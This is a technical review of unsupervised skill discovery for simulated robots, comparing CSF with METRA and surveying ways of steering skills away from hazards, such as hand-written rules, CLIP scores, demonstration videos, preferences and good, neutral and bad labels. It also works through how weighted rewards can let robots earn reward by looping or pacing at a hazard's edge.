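- They replaced the inner product Δφ·z in CSF with three other ways of scoring a transition: a single network that takes in both states at once, a Gaussian kernel and a Laplacian kernel. All three ruined the coverage.

Zheng and colleagues say the inner product matters because it matches the skill to a change in φ instead of to a single state. Two other reasons are plausible. First, the rewards Δφ·z add up to the total change in φ over an episode, so going back and forth earns nothing. A single network for both states lacks this property and could reward the same small movement repeatedly. Second, an inner product keeps rising, whereas a Gaussian score usually peaks at one value and falls beyond it.

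### How CSF compares with METRA

CSF, short for contrastive successor features, puts these findings into a simpler algorithm:

1. Run episodes with randomly drawn skills and store them.
2. Train φ on the contrastive bound, comparing each transition's own skill with 256 others. The second term has a fixed weight of 5, so there is no λ to adjust.
3. Train a network to predict the total future change in φ, with later changes counting for less. These predictions are the successor features, and they have one number for each dimension of the skill.
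4. Train the policy to choose actions whose predicted change in φ points in the direction of z.

In a test with five seeds, weights of 2, 5 and 10 in the second step gave good coverage, while weights of 1 or less reduced it. The second term therefore helps when training φ, because it keeps the steps from growing without limit, but it is harmful in the policy's reward.

Zheng and colleagues compared CSF with METRA on six tasks. Four of them used camera images: Quadruped, Humanoid, Kitchen and Robobin, in which a robot arm reaches for objects and pushes them. CSF's coverage matched METRA's on four of the six tasks, but was much higher on Robobin and lower on Quadruped. Without training the agents further, the researchers also measured how much of an episode the robot spent at a goal. CSF scored higher than METRA on Ant but somewhat lower on Quadruped, Humanoid and Kitchen. They chose this measure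 because a skill can reach a goal and then overshoot it, which a success rate doesn't show.

In some tasks, CSF and METRA used skill vectors with different numbers of dimensions. On Humanoid, for example, CSF used eight and METRA used two. Both methods are sensitive to this number, CSF more so, so the small differences between their results may come from tuning.

Park and colleagues are right that making skills distinguishable is not enough, and METRA was the first method to learn varied locomotion on these image-based robots. But they haven't shown that this requires a Wasserstein distance, and Zheng and colleagues have shown that a bound on mutual information can train φ equally well. However, rewarding the policy for the whole bound failed in Zheng and colleagues' ablation, which supports Park and colleagues' criticism as it applies to the policy. CSF maximises mutual information when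 training φ but not the policy, so its success doesn't show that DIAYN's objective works.

All three ablations used the state-based Ant. The image experiments provide evidence that CSF works as a whole, but not that each component is necessary. The ablation findings probably carry over to images, because agents trained with DIAYN stand still in both settings, but repeating the ablations on the image-based Quadruped would be a much better test.

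Meier and Mujika's method does not maximise mutual information, yet on simulated robots it scored higher on a standard estimate of mutual information than methods designed to maximise it. At least some of the older methods were therefore far from the maximum of their own objective, so their poor results reflect how they optimised it as well as what it rewards.

The dispute makes little difference to a practitioner, because both sides recommend almost the same reward. Both METRA and CSF reward the policy with Δφ·z and stop φ from growing without limit. METRA does this with an adjustable penalty, and CSF uses a contrastive term.

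### Coloured floors

The agents in these experiments could work out their location only because Park et al. and Kim et al. had coloured the floor. With the coloured floor, METRA's φ learned to track the Humanoid's x and y coordinates from images alone.

The comparison between methods is still fair. DIAYN, CIC and LSD had the same floor as METRA and failed to use it, so making location visible does not by itself make a robot travel. But the floor does limit Park and colleagues' broader claim to use no prior knowledge, because painting the coordinates onto it is a mild form of such knowledge. The agent still has to learn how colour relates to position, but the designer chose a floor whose colour depends on position.

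The pattern of the floor can matter too. Chang and colleagues wanted the scene to look the same after a left–right flip, so they made the floor's colour depend on the distance from the centre. If the camera always faces the same compass direction, the agent can still work out its position, because the colours change in opposite directions on opposite sides of the centre. If the camera turns with the robot, places at the same distance from the centre can look identical. The agent then could not tell a hazard 10 m north of the centre from safe ground 10 m south of it. Results on the image-based "Quadruped" from different papers may therefore depend on different floor patterns.

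Real buildings have doors, furniture and signs that reveal location without a painted floor, but they also have corridors that look alike, changing light and people who block the view. METRA relies on the assumptions that each observation contains everything the agent needs to know and that the environment's rules stay the same. Its success on a coloured floor supports using it where those assumptions roughly hold, but is weak evidence that it would work in a warehouse with many identical aisles.

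### Tests beyond walking robots

Video games are a useful test because nobody paints their scenery for the agent's benefit. An early success came from Meier and Mujika, whose method learns skills one after another with a separate reward network for each round:

1. Run the newest skill and store the states it visits.
2. Continue from there with random actions and store the states just beyond its reach.
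3. Train the reward network to give high values to the states just beyond reach, and low values to states that any earlier skill has visited.
4. Train a new skill on this reward, starting from what the previous skill has learned.

The researchers first tested the method in a maze that the agent saw as a 32 × 32 image with one bright pixel for its position. The method reached the far corner after about 40 rounds, whereas a random walk would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes on average. On images from Montezuma's Revenge, its skills collected the first key and reached several rooms. The researchers say computing time was the main limit, since every round trains a new policy.

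METRA and CSF have done less well in games. Zheng and colleagues tried both on a MiniHack task where the agent must find its way between five rooms through doors and corridors, and neither gave consistently stable results. The researchers suspect the cause is the discrete actions, the random layout of the rooms or the agent's partial view of the map. The fixed coloured floor in the robot experiments avoids the last two difficulties.

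The most recent test is Wayfarer, from October 2026. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* trains it on ten Atari games that require long exploration or planning. From the game images, Wayfarer learns a Laplacian representation, a set of features that change as slowly as possible over the agent's experience. Slow features tend to reflect the large-scale layout, such as which room the agent is in. Each feature u gives two skills, one for raising it and one for lowering it:

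r = u(x′) − u(x) or r = −(u(x′) − u(x)),

where x is the current image and x′ is the image a few steps later. This has the same form as METRA's reward with a skill vector that points along a single axis. Park and colleagues had suspected a link between METRA and Laplacian methods in 2023, though they had not found a formal one.

Wayfarer used the same settings for every game and achieved the best results on these ten games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. The gains were largest in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Temporal structure can therefore produce useful skills from images in settings very different from the robot simulations. But Wayfarer also learns from the game's score, so its results don't show how far the skills would have taken the agent without a task.

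A slow feature may track something outside the agent's control, such as a countdown timer or passing traffic. A skill can then earn reward for a change that would have happened anyway. This problem rarely arises on an empty floor. To prevent it, Wayfarer also trains the network that learns the features to predict the agent's actions from images several steps apart, much as ICM does over one step. This favours features that depend on what the agent does.

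METRA is partly protected against timers. If a timer runs the same way under every skill, tracking it with φ adds nothing to the objective on average, because the skill vectors have a mean of zero. Wayfarer's reward for a single feature lacks this protection.

The filter could be a disadvantage for a designer who wants the robot to avoid hazards. A person walking past is outside the robot's control, just like a timer, so features that leave out uncontrollable things may also leave out the person. Wayfarer's main network has its own image encoder, so the choice between skills can still take traffic into account, even if the skills can't.

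### Finding out why a robot stands still

The typical symptom is high discriminator accuracy with low coverage. With 16 equally likely skills, random guessing is right 6% of the time. If a discriminator is right 95% of the time but the skills cover only four floor cells, the skills differ in pose and not in location. METRA and CSF have no discriminator, but a practitioner can train one on images from the finished skills to measure accuracy. If accuracy and coverage are both low, the policy is probably ignoring the skill input, and longer training or a different skill vector is the first thing to try.

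When accuracy is high but coverage is low, the following checks help find the cause. The first two require a simulator or another way to measure the robot's true position.

1. Check whether the images reveal location. Place the robot at many known positions, train a small network to predict the position from the image, and test it at new positions. The images must come from all over the floor, because a motionless agent's own experience covers only the starting point. If the prediction fails, changing the objective won't help. Add landmarks, colour the floor or give the agent a position sensor.
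2. Run the same objective on positions and joint angles. If the robot stands still there too, as it does with DIAYN, the objective is the likely cause. Switch to METRA or CSF. If the network from the first check works well, another option is to keep DIAYN and show its discriminator only the predicted position.
3. If the robot travels with positions but not with images, as it does with LSD, look at how the method compares images. Replace pixel distance with temporal distance. If the method predicts whole images, as DADS does, let it predict a compact summary instead.
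4. If METRA or CSF itself produces still skills, check the reward. The policy should receive Δφ·z, with no average over other skills subtracted. In METRA, the average of ‖Δφ‖² should be close to 1. Then try other sizes of skill vector and train for longer. In their tests with a higher-level controller, Zheng and colleagues used skills trained for 4.8 million steps on images and 64 million on states, so an image-based agent may simply have had too little practice.
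5. If φ changes steadily while the robot stays where it is, plot φ against time. It may be following a clock or some other movement in the background. Training the encoder to predict the agent's actions, as Wayfarer does, should reduce this.

After each change, measure coverage again and watch videos of the skills, because a robot can also cover a lot of floor by rolling.

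## Specifying which regions and behaviours to avoid

Guided skill discovery needs a guidance signal, a number for how desirable each state or transition is. Most of the methods below multiply the skill reward by this number, so a robot receives little reward for moving where the number is close to 0. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain this number.

### Rules written by hand or by a language model

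If the agent observes positions and angles, a one-line rule can specify which states to avoid. In Luan and colleagues' Ant North task, for example, a state is bad unless y ≥ |x|, so only a quarter of the plane is allowed.

In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim and colleagues tested multiplying METRA's reward by a hand-written signal. To keep a robot out of one side of the floor, they set the signal to 1 in safe states and 0 in hazardous ones. This worked very well, and it also did best in a later comparison in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025).

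Behaviours were harder to specify. To make a Cheetah run without flipping, Kim and colleagues subtracted a reward for flipping from a reward for running. The body pitches as the Cheetah runs, so the combined reward sometimes penalised the running it was meant to encourage. They conclude that hand-designed rewards don't scale to several goals at once, but the fault may lie in this particular formula. Luan and colleagues' reference method also uses a hand-designed signal. Its rule counts the HalfCheetah as flipped only when its pitch passes 90 degrees, which ignores the small pitching movements of a normal gait. Every cell that the method's skills visited counted as safe.

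Yang and colleagues' method, FoG (foundation model guided skill discovery), uses a language model to write the rule. ChatGPT or Claude receives a description of the task, states and actions, and is asked for a Python function. For the HalfCheetah, the function compared one number in the state with π/2. For an Ant that had to stay in the north, it compared the y coordinate with 0. A designer could easily write either rule, so these tests mainly show that a language model can find the right entry in a list of state variables.

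The function could also read the wrong entry in the list of state values. If one version of a simulation puts x at the front of the list and another leaves it out, every later entry shifts by one place. The HalfCheetah prompt also specified an output of 1 when the robot had flipped, which is the reverse of what a guidance signal should be. Running the function on a few states with known answers would catch both mistakes.

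### Text descriptions of images

A simple rule can't read a pitch angle from 12,288 colour values. For images, FoG uses CLIP, a network that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, which are similar when the sentence describes the picture. The designer writes one sentence for the wanted state and one for the unwanted state, such as "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "The simulated two-leg robot flips over". The score of an image is

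f(s) = 1 if the image is more similar to the wanted sentence, and α otherwise,

where α is at least 0 and below 1. Yang and colleagues mostly used 0.

They also tried a graded score, which worked poorly, perhaps because it differs too little between wanted and unwanted behaviour. For example, if an image has a similarity of 0.25 to the wanted sentence and 0.20 to the unwanted one, the graded score is e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^0.20), or 0.51. Swapping the similarities gives 0.49, so the robot would earn almost the same reward upright as upside down. The yes-or-no score turns this small difference into a large one, but it also magnifies small errors.

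For regions, the sentences described the floor's colour, as in "The underneath plane is Green-Blue". This worked only because the researchers had painted the floor. In a real building, CLIP might recognise a staircase or a lawn, but it can't detect the boundary of a private plot that looks like the land around it.

Combining conditions was difficult here too. Yang and colleagues asked a Cheetah both to avoid flipping and to stay out of the area on the right, and gave a score of 1 only when an image met both conditions. The Cheetah stopped flipping but still entered the area. They found that imposing several conditions at once can restrict exploration so much that the agent satisfies only one of them or doesn't move at all.

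To test how accurate the score has to be, the researchers swapped its 0s and 1s at random with probability b. The Cheetah flipped more often as b increased, but its state coverage stayed at 29 for every value of b except 0.5, where it was 26.7. A designer who monitored only coverage would barely notice that the guidance had stopped working at b = 0.5, where the score is pure noise.

Random errors like these partly average out. With b = 0.2, upright states have an average weight of 0.8 and flipped states 0.2, so the agent still earns four times as much for staying upright.

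### Videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour

Some behaviours are easier to show than to describe. Kim and colleagues' method, DoDont, usually learns its signal from four videos of wanted behaviour (Do's) and four of unwanted behaviour (Don'ts). A classifier looks at two adjacent frames, s and s′, because a single frame can't show which way a robot is moving. Its output p̂(s, s′) lies between 0 and 1, and training minimises

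−[y ln p̂(s, s′) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p̂(s, s′))],

where y is 1 for frames from a Do video and 0 for frames from a Don't video. For two frames from a Do video, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives 2.30. The classifier then stays fixed while the agent learns its skills.

Kim and colleagues used eight videos for the locomotion tasks. They recorded the Do's from expert policies, which they had first trained on the true task reward for over 2 million steps, and took the Don'ts from an existing dataset of mostly random movement. A designer who already has such an expert policy may not need skill discovery to learn that behaviour. In the Kitchen, the Do's were a whole public dataset of demonstrations instead of four videos. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that videos from the agent's own environment are hard to get in practice.

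Videos can also leave the rule ambiguous. To mark the left side of the floor as hazardous, the researchers used videos of robots moving right as Do's and moving left as Don'ts. A classifier could separate these by direction of travel or by location. A robot on the left that is moving right, back to safety, would be a Do under the first rule and a Don't under the second.

Kim and colleagues tested smaller amounts of guidance on a Quadruped that had to learn to run. With only one video of each kind, it still learned to run, and it ran in several directions although the video showed only one direction.

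In another test, the researchers encouraged the Do's without penalising the Don'ts. They raised every classifier score below 0.5 to 0.5, so unwanted movements kept at least half the weight of the best wanted ones. The agent's running reward dropped at the start, and the agent took much longer to learn. The classifier had still trained on the Don'ts, so the test doesn't show what happens without them. Training this classifier on Do's alone would be useless, because it could reach a loss of 0 by outputting 1 every time.

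### Floor colour as a shortcut

A classifier trained on eight videos can separate them by any visible difference, including floor colour. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues showed the classifier a plain floor in their running and flipping tests. The agent didn't need a coloured floor to find its way because it received positions and joint angles instead of images.

To compare DoDont with FoG on images alone, Yang and colleagues gave both the classifier and the agent images that showed the coloured floor. They trained the classifier to more than 97% accuracy, but it had learned to rely on the colour of the ground instead of the robot's posture, and it gave high scores to unwanted postures that were not in its training videos. With this classifier, the Cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes, compared with more than 70% for METRA without guidance.

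For example, suppose the Do videos show a Cheetah running on orange ground and the Don't videos show one flipping on blue ground. The classifier can separate the videos perfectly by colour without learning about posture, so a Cheetah lying upside down on orange ground gets a high score. Accuracy on similar videos can't reveal this problem. A better check is to score clips with the colours swapped, showing a flipped Cheetah on orange ground and an upright one on blue. Recording both behaviours all over the floor should make the classifier rely less on colour.

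Floor colour is the right cue when the task is to avoid a region. DoDont learned to avoid the region on the Quadruped but failed on the Cheetah. The Cheetah classifier distinguished left from right, but its predictions were uncertain around the starting area. Yang and colleagues suspect that this uncertainty held back early exploration.

They also tested DoDont with automatic labels from CLIP, which sorted the video frames into wanted and unwanted. About 70% of these labels were correct, and the classifier trained on them was also about 70% accurate. With this classifier, the Cheetah flipped in half of its episodes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the inaccurate labels, which made the classifier consistently unreliable.

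But FoG flipped less than DoDont did with either set of labels, and its scores also come from CLIP. Accuracy alone therefore probably doesn't explain the failure, and it may matter more which states are scored wrongly. If 30% of scores are wrong at random, an upright state still has an average weight of 0.7 and a flipped one 0.3. But if the classifier always misclassifies one kind of flip, the agent gets the full reward for it and can learn to repeat it.

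These comparisons come from FoG's developers, who wrote their own code for training DoDont's classifier and ran each method three times.

### Pairwise preferences

A person who can't write a rule or record a demonstration may still be able to say which of two clips is better. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, turn such answers into a reward for each step. Their method, HaSD, uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

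P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. A network estimates the reward for each step, and training adjusts it to make the labeller's answers likely. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance. The loss is then 0.31 if the labeller did choose clip 1. If the labeller chose clip 2, it is 1.31, and training raises the rewards for the steps in clip 2 and lowers those in clip 1.

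Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of −98 and −99 also give 73%. A comparison ranks two clips but doesn't show whether either is acceptable. If both cross a hazard, the answer shows only which one the labeller disliked less.

Asking people for the reason behind a preference can help. Kazantzidis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, have people compare clips of a simulated car and say whether each clip is safe. An ordinary preference might set the target probability at 0.75, and a preference based on safety might set it at 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of ln 3, or 1.10, between the two clips' totals, while with a target of 1, training keeps increasing the difference. With real users, the safety reasons could make the car significantly safer.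 This method trains one driving agent rather than a set of skills, but HaSD could use the same kind of label.

The part of the behaviour that the preferences apply to also matters. The same group's earlier method, CDP (*Controlled Diversity with Preference*), uses preferences to find desirable regions and then learns skills that reach goals there. Hussonnois and colleagues found that the skills reached some of these goals in undesirable ways, because the preferences had no influence on the route. HaSD instead rewards every step of the route.

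Learning from preferences requires many comparisons. HaSD's standard settings allow for 1,280 in a simple two-dimensional room and 2,800 in Safety-Gymnasium. In the room, the skills matched the preferences less well with fewer comparisons, and with only 40, HaSD did about as well as LSD, which has no guidance.

A formula generated most of these preferences. In the two-dimensional room, it adds the robot's distance from the start to the length of its latest step, and subtracts 1 for each step in a hazard. A 25-step clip with 5 hazardous steps is therefore preferred to a clip with none if the robot is on average more than 0.2 units further from the start, other things being equal. A designer who wants a hazard to be strictly off limits has to tell human labellers to judge safety before distance.

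### Naming the behaviour

In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), the labeller names the behaviour in a single clip or marks it as irrelevant. The paper uses these labels because asking which of two clips is better makes little sense when one shows a good run and the other a good jump. The method, SRSD, trains a network to predict the labels and rewards each skill for behaviour that fits its assigned category.

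The paper calculates how often a randomly chosen question is informative. Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the others are evenly divided among four wanted behaviours. A category label is informative whenever the clip is relevant, which is 50% of the time. A comparison about running needs one clip of running and one of something else, which has a probability of 0.125 × 0.875, or 11%. With 16 wanted behaviours it is 3%. (Counting the two clips in either order doubles these figures, but they still shrink as behaviours are added.)

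In a two-dimensional room where each wanted behaviour meant going to a different sector, HaSD's coverage became much worse once there were four or more sectors, while SRSD covered up to 16 fairly evenly.

This advantage mostly disappears when the aim is to avoid one hazard, because there are only two categories, allowed and forbidden. According to the paper, category labels are unnecessary in that case. Marking clips as irrelevant also doesn't distinguish useless behaviour from dangerous behaviour.

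SRSD worked fairly well with few labels. On simulated robots, its skills performed worse before further training as the number of labels fell from 1,400 to 40, but even with 40 they outperformed those of ComSD, a method without guidance. Performance also fell when 10% of the labels were wrong, and fell severely when 50% were wrong, although fine-tuning on a task still improved the skills.

### Good, neutral and bad labels

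In COLLIE, people also rate one clip at a time, but only as good, neutral or bad. Luan and colleagues avoid comparisons because people often can't tell which of two clips is better, and with only 40 questions, few can be wasted.

A clip lasts 20 steps, and all its states get the same label, so 40 clips provide 800 labelled states. On the state-based robots, the agent takes about 16 million steps in training. COLLIE judges all other states by their distance in latent space to the nearest labelled ones, without training another network. If these distances are d_bad, d_neutral and d_good, the weight of a state is

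w(s) = (e^−d_neutral + 2e^−d_good) / (e^−d_bad + e^−d_neutral + e^−d_good).

The weight is always between 0 and 2, and it is 1 when all three distances are equal. For a state that has a bad label and is 3 from the nearest neutral label and 4 from the nearest good one, the three exponentials are 1, 0.050 and 0.018. The weight is (0.050 + 0.037) / 1.068, or about 0.08. For a state that is 3 from the nearest bad label and 1 from the nearest neutral and good labels, the exponentials are 0.050, 0.368 and 0.368, and the weight is about 1.40. The agent therefore receives about 17 times as much reward for the same movement in latent space in the second state.

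The weight depends only on the differences between the distances. Distances of 50, 52 and 52 give a weight of 0.32, the same as distances of 0, 2 and 2, even though every label is far away in the first case. The formula therefore doesn't make the agent more cautious in regions that nobody has labelled.

The positions of the labels also determine where COLLIE places the edge of the forbidden area. Suppose a robot walks in a straight line towards a hole. The nearest bad label is 10 units inside the edge, the nearest neutral label is 30 units outside it, and there are no good labels nearby. The weight changes sharply at the midpoint between the two labels, which is 10 units before the edge, so COLLIE discourages the robot from using the last 10 units of safe ground. If the bad label is 30 units inside and the neutral one 10 units outside, COLLIE treats the first 10 units of the hole as safe.

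### The assumption behind COLLIE

COLLIE assumes that states close together in latent space are very likely to be equally desirable, a property Luan and colleagues call semantic coherence. They point out that raw states lack this property, because a standing robot and a fallen one can differ in only a few numbers. To obtain it in latent space, they build on the observation that successive states in an episode are usually equally desirable. METRA's limit on φ already keeps successive states close together.

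The limit keeps states that are close in time close in latent space, but it doesn't keep other states apart. With a two-dimensional latent space, φ mostly tracks position, so it could place a standing robot and a fallen one at almost the same point. A label for one would then apply to the other. The assumption suits regions better than postures, unless the latent space has enough dimensions to represent posture too. It also fails at the edge of a hazard, where a single step can change a state from safe to unsafe.

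Luan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, the error rate of this nearest-label rule is at most 2P − 1.5P², where P is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If P is 10%, for example, the limit is 18.5%. The proof assumes that the labelled states are drawn independently, but COLLIE chooses which clips to label, so we can infer little from the result about COLLIE's accuracy with 40 clips.

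Another test gives only ambiguous support for the assumption. The researchers replaced METRA's limit with one based on the straight-line distance between raw states. Safe state coverage fell from 1,333 to 658 on Ant North, and from 216 to 104 on the HalfCheetah task that forbids flipping. This change also affects how the skills explore, because it makes the underlying method similar to LSD. On the HalfCheetah task, LSD without guidance scores 116 less than METRA, close to the drop of 112 here, so the loss may have nothing to do with the labels. A clearer test would keep METRA's limit and change only the distance used to look up labels.

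### Choosing what to label

Because COLLIE needs labels near the states it evaluates, it selects clips that are unlike those already labelled. In each session, it draws 50 clips from stored experience and scores every state with APT's nearest-neighbour reward, computed from the five nearest labelled states instead of visited ones. It then shows the labeller the five clips with the highest total scores.

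In Ant Hole, where the agent must avoid four holes, this selection gave a safe state coverage of 1,149, compared with 634 for clips chosen at random. Choosing the clips with the most uncertain weights gave 1,034 in Ant Hole, but only −80 in Ant Range, where the agent must stay inside a circle and COLLIE scored 330. Luan and colleagues explain that this strategy refines known boundaries and neglects unexplored areas. COLLIE measures these distances between raw states because latent distances worked worse in Ant Hole, perhaps because the latent space is still undeveloped early in training.

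### Fewer labels and noisy boundaries

The table shows how COLLIE's safe state coverage depends on the number and accuracy of its labels. Each entry gives the average and standard deviation of five runs, and a dash means the researchers report no result.

| Labels | Ant North | Ant Hole | Ant Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clips | 1,333 ± 129 | 1,149 ± 127 | 362 ± 95 |
| 20 clips | 1,036 ± 592 | 830 ± 244 | – |
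| 10 clips | 801 ± 654 | 766 ± 220 | – |
| 40 clips, random labels in a band 0.5 wide along the boundary | 1,185 ± 125 | – | 369 ± 52 |
| 40 clips, random labels in a band 1 wide along the boundary | 1,084 ± 136 | – | 361 ± 44 |

With only 10 or 20 labels, COLLIE's results on Ant North vary too much for a designer to rely on a single run, so Luan and colleagues are generous in concluding that it works with so few. In Ant Hole, METRA without any labels scored 1,179, well above COLLIE with 10. METRA walks through the holes, but it covers so much safe ground that its score remains high. With COLLIE, a few badly placed labels can put large safe areas off limits.

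COLLIE tolerated errors near the boundary well, but the boundary test doesn't cover accidental errors elsewhere, such as a labeller pressing the wrong button for a clip in the middle of the safe region. Because COLLIE uses only the nearest label of each kind instead of averaging over several, one such mistake would create a forbidden patch around that clip.

### Simulated labellers and people

Most of these results involve no human labellers:

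| Method | Source of the signal in the main tests | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| DoDont | Recordings of trained policies and existing datasets | Chose which recordings to use |
| HaSD | A formula that simulates preferences | The researchers compared 1,400 pairs of clips in an hour |
| SRSD | Task rewards that simulate category labels | The researchers labelled 400 clips in about 20 minutes |
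| COLLIE | The task's own rules | People labelled 40 clips in each of five runs |
| FoG | A language model or CLIP | Ten people judged videos of the finished skills |

The human labels worked about as well as the simulated ones. In Ant Range, COLLIE scored 361 with human labels and 362 with simulated labels. HaSD's result is less direct, because the researchers trained a reward model on their 1,400 answers and then used the model's outputs as the answers during training.

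Labellers for HaSD and SRSD needed only about three seconds per answer because they looked at a drawing of the robot's path instead of a video. COLLIE's labellers also saw drawn paths. But if a person can judge a path from a map, the designer can usually write the rule down. Human judgement is more valuable for postures and movements, which none of these three tests covered.

Human labellers may also be too lenient. In SRSD, they disagreed with simulated labellers on 30% of clips, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside the target region. This is harmless for a target, but a labeller who is equally lenient about the edge of a hole will mark dangerous states as safe.

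### Which signal to use

The choice depends mostly on what the designer can measure and what data are available.

- If the agent or the simulator can measure the relevant position or angle, write a rule with a threshold. This also works for an agent that sees only images, provided the simulator can compute the signal during training. A language model can write the function for someone who doesn't know the format of the state.
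- If there are only images, but the unwanted state is visible and easy to describe, use CLIP with two sentences. Test them on sample images first, and avoid combining several conditions.
- If recordings of good and bad behaviour in the same environment already exist, train a classifier as in DoDont. Make sure that both kinds of recording show the same range of backgrounds.
- If there are no recordings but someone can answer a few dozen questions during training, use good, neutral and bad labels. They suit regions best. Collect at least 40, since results with 10 or 20 varied widely.
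- If the labeller can rank behaviours but can't say what makes one acceptable, use pairwise preferences and plan for more than a thousand answers. If the aim is to get several different kinds of behaviour, ask for category labels instead.

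## Building the avoidance signal into the reward or a constraint

A guidance signal has no effect until it enters training, and there are three common ways to put it there. The same signal can keep a robot out of a hazard under one rule and let it walk through under another. With Δφ again standing for φ(s′) − φ(s), the rules are:

- Multiply the skill reward by a weight w that is low for unwanted states, so that r = w Δφ·z. DoDont, FoG and COLLIE do this.
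- Add the signal g to the skill reward with a coefficient α, so that r = Δφ·z + αg. HaSD does this.
- Keep the skill reward as it is and cap the expected cost, using a Lagrange multiplier as an adjustable penalty. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, do this with a method called SASD. (The first author is Sunin Kim, not Hyunseung Kim of the DoDont paper.)

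### Crossing a hazard under each rule

In this hypothetical calculation, a skill lasts 100 steps and can move φ by 1 per step in the direction of z. After 50 safe steps, the agent reaches a hazardous region that takes 20 steps to cross, with safe ground beyond it. It can stop at the edge, or cross and spend the last 30 steps on the far side.

| Rule | Return for stopping | Return for crossing | Better choice |
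|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 50 | 100 | Cross |
| Weight of 0 in the hazard | 50 | 80 | Cross |
| Added cost c per hazardous step | 50 | 100 − 20c | Cross if c is below 2.5 |
| Cap of 0 on hazardous steps | 50 | Breaks the cap | Stop |

A weight of 0 cancels the reward for the 20 hazardous steps, but the agent still earns 30 on the other side. A penalty of 1 per step would have the same effect here. A negative weight would be a poor way to strengthen the deterrent, because the agent could then earn reward by walking backwards inside the hazard.

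The penalty needed to stop the agent from crossing the hazard depends on the layout. If the hazard took only 5 steps to cross, the return for crossing would be 100 − 5c, and c would have to exceed 10. Narrower hazards therefore need a higher penalty per step. Discounting later rewards by 1% per step, as METRA does, lowers the threshold in the original example from 2.5 to about 2.2.

A weight of 0 works much better when the robot can go round. In COLLIE's Ant Hole task, the holes have a radius of 12 and their centres lie 20 from the start. If φ follows the robot's position, a skill that goes round a hole loses about 3.7 units of progress, while one that walks through the middle loses the reward for 24 units.

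But the skills then miss the safe ground behind the holes. Luan and colleagues found these "dead zones" even with a hand-designed weight. Once a skill has passed a hole, it earns the most reward by moving parallel to its skill vector z, so it doesn't turn in behind the hole. Increasing z from two dimensions to four did not help. Luan and colleagues suggest combining the method with a novelty reward.

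If a skill points into a hazard and there is no way around it, a weight of 0 does not discourage the skill from entering, because walking in and standing still both earn 0. With a weight slightly above 0, walking in earns more than standing still. This assumes that φ is fixed, but φ also changes during training and may come to assign such a skill a different direction on the floor.

### How a distance becomes a weight

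The weight comes from changing the distance in distance-maximising skill discovery. METRA allows φ to change by at most 1 per step. Kim and colleagues first replace this 1 with the output of their video classifier:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ w.

φ can then barely move during an unwanted transition, so the transition earns little reward. To move w from the limit into the reward, they substitute φ = wφ̃. If w is constant, Δφ equals wΔφ̃, the limit becomes ‖Δφ̃‖ ≤ 1, and the reward becomes wΔφ̃·z. This is METRA with one extra line of code.

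A useful guidance signal isn't constant, however. When w varies between states, the substitution gives

Δφ = w(s) Δφ̃ + [w(s′) − w(s)] φ̃(s′).

The weighted reward leaves out the second term, which can be large. Suppose φ̃(s′) has length 50 and w falls from 1 to 0.9 in one step. The second term then has length 5, while the first has length at most 1. Luan and colleagues call the two forms "nearly equivalent" and assume that w is positive and changes continuously. Yang and colleagues call them equivalent, but FoG's score jumps between 1 and α. With their usual α of 0, the substitution would require dividing by zero.

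The two forms can also reward different behaviour. Suppose the hazard is a lake with w = 0. Under the modified limit, φ can't change anywhere in the lake, so it must have the same value all along the shore. A robot that walks round from one shore to the other then earns nothing in total, even though it stayed on safe ground. The weighted reward avoids this because φ̃ may still change by up to 1 per step everywhere. (In practice, training checks the limit only on transitions the agent has experienced, so the effect is weaker if the agent rarely enters the lake.)

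The weighted form also guides the policy sooner, because under the modified limit the signal reaches the policy only after φ has learned from it. Kim and colleagues compared the two forms on a Quadruped, using videos of running as examples of wanted behaviour. With the modified limit, the running reward fell at first and the robot took a long time to learn to stand up again, whereas with the weighted form it picked up the wanted behaviour early in training.

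Another reason Luan and colleagues used the weighted form is that putting w in the limit made φ unstable, because w keeps changing as COLLIE's labels arrive during training. COLLIE still uses w when it trains φ, but as a factor on the term that rewards movement along z. DoDont trains φ exactly as METRA does and applies the weight only to the policy's reward.

### Loops that earn a reward

METRA's rewards telescope, so a robot that returns to its starting point earns a total of 0. This no longer holds when the rewards are weighted. Suppose a robot takes 10 steps in the direction of z over safe ground and returns in 10 steps through a region with a weight of 0. METRA's total reward would be 10 − 10 = 0, but the weighted total is 10 − 0 = 10, because the negative rewards on the way back are multiplied by 0. In a 200-step episode, the robot could repeat the loop ten times and earn 100, even though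 it ends where it started.

The other rules don't have this problem. With a penalty of c per hazardous step, the total reward for each loop is −10c. With w in the limit on φ, the total is 0, because φ has the same value whenever the robot is back at the start.

The agent doesn't even need a separate way back, because COLLIE takes the weight from the state the agent is leaving. At the edge of a hazard with a weight of 0, a step into the hazard earns 1 and a step back out loses nothing, so pacing across the edge earns an average of 0.5 per step. In the crossing example, an agent that reached the edge and then paced for 50 steps would earn 75, slightly less than the 80 for crossing. If the hazard took 30 steps to cross, crossing would earn only 70 and pacing would earn more.

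FoG takes the weight from the state the agent is entering, so the problem affects skills that point away from the hazard. An agent following one of these skills can step back into the hazard without penalty and earn 1 for stepping out. Averaging the weights of the two states would remove the incentive to pace in and out, because the two steps would cancel, but it would not remove the incentive for loops that return by a different route.

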